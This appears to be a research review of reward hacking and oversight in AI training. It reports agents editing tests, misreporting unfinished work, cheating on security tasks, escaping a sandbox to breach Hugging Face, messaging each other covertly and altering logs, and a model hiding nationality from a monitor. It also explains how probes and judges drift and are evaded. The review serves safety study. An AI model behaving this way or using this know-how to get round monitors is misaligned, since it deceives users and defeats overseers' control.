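$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\ \big|\ y\text{ contains }t\big]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would get from a perfect verifier, and $C(t)$ is the average of $A^*(y)$ over responses with the pattern. A negative $C(t)$ means these responses are worse than average. Rewarding such a pattern tends to cause a collapse if the model already produced it often before training. If $C(t)$ is positive, rewarding a common pattern usually leads to a plateau, because the model keeps some of the good work that goes with the pattern.

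The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

How widely an error applies may also affect hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) varies how many prompts share the same wrong answer while keeping the rate of wrong acceptances fixed. It reports that sharing an error can both suppress and amplify hacking.

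### Real monitors against random errors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, applied the same comparison to monitors that look for hacks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without a chain of thought, and ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds. They used three environments in which the model came to hack without any prompting or preparation:

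- **Coding.** A solution earned 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing the tests, but a flaw allowed the model to overwrite the tests.
- **Medical chat.** An answer earned 1.0 for agreeing with a physician, or 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient had suggested.
- **Biographies.** The reward combined accuracy, quality and detail, with double weight on detail, so the model could gain by inventing facts.

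The team started with coding and used two monitors. One was a probe they had trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. They aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, and the model lost 3.0 points for each alarm.

For comparison, the team simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping the true labels. The table shows how the monitors performed on coding examples before training. The figures for the simulated monitors follow from how the team made them. The last column is recall minus the false positive rate.

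| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Simulated, 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Most runs with the real probe or judge still ended in reward hacking. Models trained against the judge finished slightly better at solving problems than before training, and those trained against the probe finished slightly worse. Both were far behind models trained without the loophole. The simulated 90% and 70% monitors did at least as well as the real monitors at preventing hacking and preserving performance. The result for the 70% monitor is more informative because the judge was much more accurate than that before training. Unlike the simulated monitor's errors, the judge's errors had a pattern that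 the model could learn.

### When honest work pays better

Wong and colleagues compare average rewards to explain why the 90% monitor works. A successful hack earns 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing the tests, but 90% of the time it loses 3.0. An honest attempt also earns 0.5, solves the problem about 35% of the time, and loses 3.0 to a false alarm 10% of the time.

$$\text{hack: } 0.5+3.0-0.9\times3.0=0.8$$

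$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.5+0.35\times3.0-0.1\times3.0=1.25$$

The paper describes the false alarms as falling on correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 is right only if they fall on 10% of all honest attempts. If they fell only on correct ones, the average reward for an honest attempt would be about 1.45. Honest work has a higher average reward than hacking in both cases.

The same sums give a general rule. Let $C$ be the reward for passing the tests, $P$ the penalty and $s$ the honest success rate. An honest attempt earns more on average than a hack when

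$$(\text{recall}-\text{false positive rate})\times P>(1-s)\times C$$

With equal reward and penalty and a 35% success rate, recall must exceed the false positive rate by more than 0.65 for honest attempts to earn more than hacks. The 90% monitor comfortably meets this condition. The 70% monitor doesn't, since a hack would average 1.4 against 0.65 for an honest attempt. The real monitors therefore did no better than one that should fail under this rule. The judge started at 0.64, just below the threshold, so some of its failure may have come from being too weak before training began, and even a small loss of recall during training would have widened the shortfall.

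The averages also hide differences between problems. On a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt under the 90% monitor earns 0.2 and a hack still earns 0.8. Training may therefore reinforce hacking on the hardest problems even when honest attempts earn more on average.

### What training did to the monitors

In the runs that penalized the model for responses the probe flagged, hacking first spread through the kinds of hacks the probe had missed from the start. Once hacking was common, the model's activations also began to change in ways that lowered the probe's scores. Wong and colleagues measured this effect by running the probe on the trained and original models' activations for the same responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe scored the trained model's activations 0.24 lower on average.

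They call this change representation drift and interpret it as learned evasion. The drop was largest in the layer the probe read, which fits their interpretation. But the probe was trained on examples of deception, so its scores might also fall if practice at hacking changed whether the model represented the behaviour as deceptive. The probe became less useful under either explanation.

The judge also became less accurate during training, by 43% on the first three seeds. The team searched for features of responses that correlated with the judge's mistakes. Several of these features became more common among hacks under monitoring, including one that rose from 5% to 29%.

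Three other judges not used in training lost nearly as much accuracy on the same runs, between 30% and 34%. The estimates are uncertain, and the team suggests that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. Still, the result weakens the case for holding back a monitor that is just another language model reading the same text. A held-back monitor is a useful check only if its mistakes differ enough from those of the monitor used in training.

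A monitor can also deteriorate when no hacking occurs. In one run, the researchers made the probe so sensitive that it flagged about 60% of responses at first, all of them wrongly. The penalty suppressed hacking completely, and the number of alarms fell almost to zero. But the probe's recall on a fixed set of known hacks also fell, from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the hacking and alarm rates would probably have seen the run as a success.

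### How hard to penalize

If the penalty is too small, hacking still earns more reward than honest attempts. With a penalty of 1.5 instead of 3.0 in the coding environment, a hack earns 2.0 even under a perfect monitor, while an honest attempt averages 1.55. In the experiments, low penalties and monitors with low recall failed to reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues measured each intervention's strength as the monitor's average penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Stronger interventions were associated with less hacking (correlation −0.65).

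For probes, they were also associated with more representation drift, though more weakly. When the team doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up giving useless answers that avoided the penalty in 40% of runs. The reward for correct work had become too small compared with the reward for a low monitor score.

Screening, which drops flagged responses from training, removes the direct incentive to lower the monitor's score. With probes, it prevented representation drift, but the model could still hack in ways the probe already missed. Screening didn't help with judges. Even with perfect labels, it failed in four of ten runs because it removed successful hacks without penalizing them. Training still included failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct solutions that also overwrote them, so overwriting continued to spread.

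### Better monitors and easier problems

Stronger judges stayed more reliable during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had similar accuracy on coding examples before training (85.2% and 85.7%), but GLM lost less accuracy during training, and models trained against it solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen but made GLM worse, so extra reasoning doesn't reliably help.

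The team also trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored coding runs. It classified 93.5% of test examples correctly and suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in runs with seven new seeds. The repeats showed no representation drift, but in the runs with new seeds the probe's scores fell by 0.32, at least as much as with the original probe. The seeds mainly changed the order of the training problems, so even a small difference between runs mattered. A developer can build such a probe only after finding the hack, and repeating the run with a new probe is probably too expensive for most large models.

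Making the problems easier reduced hacking without any change to the monitor. On the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, every unmonitored run ended in hacking. On easier problems, with an initial success rate of 49%, only 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Running the easy runs for twice as long changed almost nothing, so the easier problems hadn't just postponed the hacking. This fits the reward comparison. When the penalty equals the reward, raising the success rate from 20% to 49% lowers the required difference between recall and the false positive rate from 0.80 to 0.51. However, developers often want to train on hard problems, because the model hasn't learned to solve them yet.

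Other researchers have tried repairing the evaluator or using a better one for some training steps. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained a judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted. Across ten runs, the average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, but a new search still found inputs that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier in place of their flawed one at regular intervals. Using it every tenth step was enough to overcome a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the pattern that triggered the flawed verifier's error and learned to combine it with correct work.

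### How far the lessons carried over

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to medical chat and biographies. They lowered the alarm thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and screened responses with the probe instead of penalizing them. The table compares hacking rates with those in unmonitored training.

| Environment | Monitor | Before the changes | After the changes |
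|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to the rate seen after training without the loophole. The probe did this with a threshold that flagged 48% of honest answers in advance testing, and it lowered performance by only 1.2 points. A high false positive rate may be acceptable when flagging a response only removes it from training.

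The biography probe did much worse, catching 68% of the examples in its test data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. Both the easier problems and screening slightly increased hacking. The improved judge stopped the hacking but didn't fully restore accuracy. On average, 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies were accurate, compared with 11% after unmonitored training and 49% after training without the extra reward for detail.

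### What would settle the question for large models

These experiments are good evidence that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how reliable it will be once a model is trained against it, but they are much weaker evidence about how often monitors fail in large models. Wong and colleagues used one model with 4 billion parameters and no chain of thought, and they knew each loophole in advance. A larger model might find subtler weaknesses, but it might also solve more problems honestly, which would reduce the reward for hacking. The wider literature also covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters.

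A more decisive experiment would train reasoning models of several sizes, up to the largest in use, on tasks where hidden checks can show whether a response is a hack. The people who build the monitors should know about only some of the loopholes. For each size, the researchers would compare training without a monitor, with penalties from a real monitor, with screening by that monitor, and with penalties from a simulated monitor that has the same recall and false positive rate but makes its errors at random. They would need many seeds, because runs with identical settings can end very differently.

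Throughout training, they would measure the recall of the training monitor and several reserved monitors on a fixed set of hacks and on the model's latest ones. The reserved monitors should include another judge that reads the same text and others that use different evidence, such as internal activations or the record of commands. If the real monitor did as well as the simulated one and kept its recall, that would support penalizing what it flags. If its recall fell while a reserved monitor's held steady, developers would have good reason to keep that kind of monitor out of training. If recall fell for all the monitors, reserving one would offer little protection, and developers would need to rely more on closing loopholes and on checks that don't involve a learned evaluator.

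## Does longer and more autonomous work outrun the evaluator?

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, each monitor judged one response at a time, such as a coding solution or a short biography. Developers now let agents work on their own for long periods, and an evaluator may have to judge thousands of actions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the model-testing organization METR, reports that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

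### What autonomy changes

Small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions and a monitor flags one honest action in a thousand. If these mistakes are independent, an honest run has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. To bring that chance down to 5%, the developer would have to raise the alarm threshold until the monitor flagged only about one honest action in 39,000, and the monitor would then miss more hacks.

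A developer can avoid this problem by scoring only the final result, but then all 2,000 actions share one score. In group relative policy optimization, every action in a high-scoring attempt gets the same positive advantage. If the agent used ten actions to copy an answer and the other 1,990 were honest, training reinforces the copying too.

An agent that can run commands may also be able to edit the tests or logs that its judge reads, whereas a chatbot can only try to persuade its judge. The agent usually writes the final summary too, and a busy reviewer may read that instead of the log.

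### Reports of work that never happened

These summaries are often wrong about what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files, such as vetting mathematical proofs or looking for security flaws in a billing service. The files fit within every model's context window, and the researchers didn't break any tools or withhold anything the agent needed.

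The study tested 12 models, with 20 runs per task, though Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. The transcripts showed which files each agent opened. A file counted as opened if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent or a subagent (a second agent that handles part of the job). A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the list of files with the agent's final report.

Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs. It claimed a full review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the unopened files in 27.5%. The table shows four of the models.

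| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: didn't mention it | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |

In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, requiring agents to use subagents made their reviews more complete. But when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

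The researchers had also planted defects in the files. When agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% when they opened every file. When they admitted that they hadn't opened every file, they missed even more, 76.8%, so the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% otherwise. Overclaiming is harmful because it leaves the user with no reason to check the unread files.

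These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and deeply nested partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. It counted only severe cases, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the rates above.

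A report can also mislead when every step it describes is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that 69.3% of the false claims it classified in agents' reports overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the user's request was still unfinished. An evaluator would have to compare the log with the request to notice, because the tests didn't reveal the mistake.

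Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, though they didn't test this. They note that OpenAI blamed such rewards for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks, they say, and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after that change and were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

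### Attempts to cheat on security tasks

An agent that leaves something out of its report might still admit it when asked. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules limited what they could attack and how, and nobody prompted them to cheat. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut.

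All five models attempted it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates from 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With this many runs, each rate has a margin of error of at least two to three percentage points. The gap between the top and bottom models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the others is uncertain. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't part of the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

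A language-model monitor produced these counts by reading each run's reasoning and actions. AISI calls them lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. That is true only if the missed cheating runs outnumber the false alarms, which AISI tried to reduce by revising the monitor several times.

Asking the models about their actions was unreliable. They didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often mentioned the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks this may sometimes have been a real misunderstanding, and confession training would not help much in those cases.

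Reading the chain of thought also missed some cheating, because models often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, the model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before the model took it anyway, which left evidence for the monitor to find. AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so this part of the study covers only three models.

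In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have worked against a less secure system.

### The Hugging Face breach

That same month, OpenAI's agents succeeded in something similar during a test of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the open internet.

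In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that the agents got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used that service to leave messages for each other. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their tasks, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into part of its production systems. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI describes the search for solutions as reward hacking.

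The monitoring partly worked. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5 they discovered that agents had taken control of the package service, so they took it offline and made several fixes. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents found another way out the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realised that the agents were exchanging messages, or why it mattered. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on July 19, after the breach.

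OpenAI's analysis links the behaviour to long work on tasks that may have no solution. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to probe the sandbox and join the message board.

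Training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it exactly and earned the reward. OpenAI later reviewed the models' chains of thought and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident.

Some agents also tried to hide how they had found an answer by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR report that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, and that the models wrote openly about these attempts in their chains of thought.

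OpenAI also ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose those runs after it knew what had happened. A flag also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff had already seen a relevant alert in June and let the run continue.

### Why oversight may get harder

Two months before the breach, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a broader assessment of how well people can oversee AI models. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities and reviewed the literature. They concluded that current oversight depends on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

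The most important of these features is that models reason in readable text. According to the executive summary that Taylor posted, the chain of thought is the most informative signal for monitoring, and watching actions alone gives a minimum level of oversight that isn't sufficient. Future models might reason or store memories in a form that people can't read. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes it harder to predict their behaviour elsewhere.

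The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. It examines four sources of evidence, including messages between agents, which the breach showed people can easily overlook. But the report collects expert judgements rather than measuring a decline in oversight. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing methods largely work well on today's models. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

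### Comparing transcripts side by side

Showing monitors several long runs at once can help them judge each one better. A strange edit to a test file may look reasonable until the monitor sees that other agents didn't need it. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their dataset, TRACE, contains 517 transcripts of coding work, 249 of them honest, and covers 54 types of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

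GPT-5.2, the best monitor, scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and honest transcripts, so it isn't the share of hacks caught. Random guessing would score about 50%. On TRACE's mix of transcripts, a monitor that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught about one hack in eight, and 63% if it caught about one in three. Comparing transcripts helps, but the best monitor still misses many hacks.

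Groups of five gave most of the benefit, and groups of ten added little more. The monitors were good at recognising mechanical hacks, such as changing a test, but bad at recognising hacks that required them to understand the purpose of the work. They sometimes excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the agent had been open about taking a shortcut. An agent's own account can therefore mislead a monitor even when the monitor has the whole transcript.

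TRACE transcripts average only 26 messages, and TRACE put no more than ten in a group because some models couldn't read more text at once. Ten records of day-long work would be far longer, so a monitor would have to compare summaries or extracts, which might leave out the hack.

The method also worked better when 90% of the attempts in the group were honest than when 25% were. In training, hacks become more common as the model learns them. If seven of eight attempts use the same trick, the honest attempt looks like the outlier. Comparing new attempts with a stored set of honest ones might avoid this, but the study didn't test that.

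### Keeping the score out of the agent's reach

A developer can also design the test environment so that the agent can't alter its own score. For example, the agent could work on one machine, and the developer could then copy its code to a second machine that holds the tests and run them there with a fresh copy of the testing tool. The configuration file that makes failed tests report as passes would then have no effect, unless the developer copied it across with the code. A system outside the agent's control could also record each command as the agent runs it.

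The evidence for protected scoring is mostly indirect, because none of these studies compares the same agents with and without it. OpenAI says the agents failed to alter the record because they couldn't reach the logs that the graders used. AISI credits the design of its infrastructure with stopping the model that tried to break in. The agent that copied the software library exploited a gap in the separation between agents and scoring.

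Tests need to be hidden from agents as well as protected from tampering. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from file parsers to operating system kernels. The agents could see some of the tests, but not others that simulated real use. Every leading model did very well on the visible tests but had systematic failures on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the answers to the visible tests. It didn't have to tamper with anything, so a secure machine alone would not have stopped it. Some of the failures were subtle bugs rather than hacks.

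Protected scoring is probably the best of these remedies for tasks with a clear result, because it doesn't depend on a monitor's judgement. It helps less with work like the file reviews in OverclaimBench, where no test can establish whether a report is good. In those cases, a developer can still protect the log and check the report against it.

### Rewarding steps by approval

The third remedy changes what the agent has an incentive to do. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action that looks harmless but makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such plans because it rewards an action partly for what follows. At step $i$, it favours the action that maximises the expected value of

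$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which replaces this sum with

$$r^I_i+r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps the overseer expects to be useful. It earns nothing extra if a step helps in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

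In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code then earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. Ordinary training with $\gamma=1$ adds the two rewards, so trivial tests lead to a total of 1.9 and thorough tests to 1.5. MONA counts only the 0.9 for the tests, so the agent has no reason to switch to trivial ones. In the experiment, ordinary training led to trivial tests and code that failed the researchers' own tests. With the same rewards for each step, MONA produced better code, even though its measured reward was lower.

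In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality and found almost none, but the ordinarily trained model still scored higher than it could have without that information. It had learned to pass the information on by describing the finances of applicants of some nationalities more negatively. The MONA model didn't do this, and changing the nationality on the form had no effect on its decisions. The monitor may not have caused the ordinarily trained model to hide the information, though, because the model also hid it in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

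In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view and score twice, while the MONA agent didn't.

MONA's approval must not depend on what happens later. In one test, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from the rewritten loan application, and the researchers based approval on that decision. The model learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the hack came back. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. And the agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good in advance. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the models of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first.

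Both language-model experiments with MONA had only two steps. A day-long task might have thousands, and an overseer would have to approve each one. A developer could approve larger steps instead, but MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. The method therefore needs an overseer that can judge fairly large pieces of work.

### Does longer work leave more evidence?

Some of these findings support a more optimistic view. A long hack may require the agent to search for a weakness, try several attacks and cover its tracks, and each action gives a monitor another chance to notice. If a hack leaves $k$ traces and the monitor has an independent chance $q$ of recognising each one, the chance that it catches the hack is

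$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If a hack leaves ten traces and the evaluator has an independent 20% chance of catching each, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one. In OverclaimBench, counting the opened files in the log exposed false claims that a reader of the report would have believed. The agents in the Hugging Face breach left weeks of evidence, including messages to each other and explicit plans to deceive the grader.

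The formula overestimates the chance of detection when the monitor's mistakes are correlated. If the monitor judges the first trace harmless because it misinterprets the task, it will probably do the same with the other nine, and the chance of catching the hack stays near 20%. More actions also produce more false alarms. Some hacks involve few actions even in a long run. An agent that skips a file, for example, leaves no suspicious action, so someone has to think to check for the omission.

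The evidence so far shows that long work outruns an evaluator that relies on the agent's report, but not that it outruns one that reads a protected log. Neither AISI's study nor OverclaimBench measured how a monitor's recall changes with task length. Cheating rates don't measure this either, because agents might cheat more on long tasks while the monitor catches a larger share of the cheating.

Researchers could test this by giving agents tasks that take a skilled person one, four, sixteen and sixty-four hours. The share of impossible tasks should be the same at each length, since otherwise a rise in hacking might come from difficulty rather than length. Hidden checks would establish which runs contained a hack. The researchers would then measure recall at each length for evaluators that see the final report alone, the full log, or the full log plus hidden test results. They would hold the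 false alarm rate per run constant and limit the evaluator's compute to a fixed share of the agent's.

If recall from the full log stayed level or rose as tasks got longer, developers could rely on better logs and more computing power for monitors. If it fell, they would need to break long jobs into pieces that an evaluator can still judge. The researchers should also record when the evaluator raised each alarm, because detecting a hack after the run has ended is too late to prevent the damage, even if the reward can still be withheld.

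## How images and video give models new ways to satisfy an evaluator

An evaluator can read all of an agent's log because the log is text. When a task involves an image or a video, some of the evidence is outside the text, and most rewards don't check it. An answer has visual grounding if it depends on what the image or video shows. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, can answer a question about a chart correctly without reading the chart, and an evaluator can't tell from the answer whether it did.

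### Why grounding is hard to reward

A typical reward for a response $o$ to a question with correct answer $y$ is the one that Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use:

$$r(o,y)=\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{o\text{ gives the answer }y\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{o\text{ has the right format}\}$$

Each $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The image doesn't appear in the formula, so a lucky guess from the wording of the question earns as much as a careful reading of the diagram.

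Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on geometry problems to see how much it learns from the images, and tested it with the real diagrams. Training with the diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 points, from 17.5%. Training with a blank grey canvas in place of every diagram still raised it by 12.5 points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training with the grey canvas produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams. The trained models needed the diagrams during the test, but much of their improvement didn't depend on seeing diagrams during training.

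Longer training sometimes made the model worse at reading images. In two runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, accuracy on the geometry problems rose to 43.6% and 45.3%, but success at finding named points in a plot and reading their coordinates fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on the same test in a separate experiment, so the decline isn't inevitable.

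*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance in a model's mistakes on illustrated maths problems. Training on final answers greatly reduced logical errors but barely reduced misreadings of the picture.

A developer can keep the reward and change the task so that the model has to use the image. Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The question didn't name the point, so the model had to find it in the plot. Accuracy on crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Adding a caption that gave away the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds. This is good evidence that what the model learns depends on whether a shortcut is available, and not on the reward formula alone. But these plots were generated by a program, so every coordinate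 was known. Writing questions about ordinary photographs or videos that nobody could answer from the text is probably much harder.

### Answering from language habits

When a model is asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has, it may say four out of habit. That answer is usually right, so training will reinforce the habit until the model is shown a dog with three legs. Wang and colleagues list this kind of guessing as one of three main patterns of reward hacking in vision-language models.

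Several studies suggest that models often answer questions about images without relying on the images. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), removing the images lowered a trained model's score only from 62.0% to 58.3%, and *MIRAGE* (2026) found that leading models earned more than half of their benchmark scores without images. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) examines the problem in video and links the strength of the reward to whether such shortcuts form and whether they can be reversed.

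### Inventing evidence for a right answer

Some models can crop an image to zoom in on a detail before they answer, but the crops can be a misleading record of what the model examined. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large photographs. GPT-4o then checked whether any of the crops showed the object. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's had a crop that did. In one example, the model cropped the wrong region, gave a false analysis of it and still answered correctly.

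A wrong crop wasn't the evidence it appeared to be, but it doesn't prove that the model guessed, because the model had also seen the whole photograph. The importance of crops also varies between models. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that random crops barely affected DeepEyes but badly hurt another model, Mini-o3.

The reward may explain some of this. According to *FaithEyes* (2026), many training methods give a bonus whenever the model uses a tool and answers correctly, whether or not the tool helped. A model that answers correctly therefore gets the same bonus for cropping empty sky as for cropping the right object.

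Hou and colleagues instead reward the crops directly. Their judge receives only the question and the crop, so the model's description of the crop can't affect the judgment. The trained model cropped the right object more often without losing accuracy. But the training judge and the faithfulness test used almost the same question, so some of the improvement may be specific to that question. A model could also choose its answer before cropping, then crop the right object just to get the reward.

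### Gaming a location metric

A model asked to find something in an image often draws a box around it. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the model's box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose the correct box is 10 units wide, and the model predicts a box of the same size but 6 units too far to the right. Its IoU is 4/16, or 0.25. If the model doubles the width of its box without moving the centre, the IoU rises to 9/21, or 0.43. The model is no better at finding the target, and a click on the centre of the box would miss in both cases.

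*GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai et al., 2025) found this behaviour in a model that learned to locate buttons and other items on a computer screen. Rewarding IoU made the model's boxes too large and its clicks less accurate. Rewarding a hit, meaning that the centre of the box fell inside the target, improved the clicks but made the boxes too small. Combining the two rewards with a third that compared the edges of the boxes improved results on both measures.

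Wang and colleagues cite this work by Zhou and colleagues as showing that models expand a box to cover the entire image, but Zhou and colleagues report only that the boxes were significantly too large. If a button filled 1% of the screen, a box around the whole screen would score only 0.01, so IoU rewards a moderately oversized box instead.

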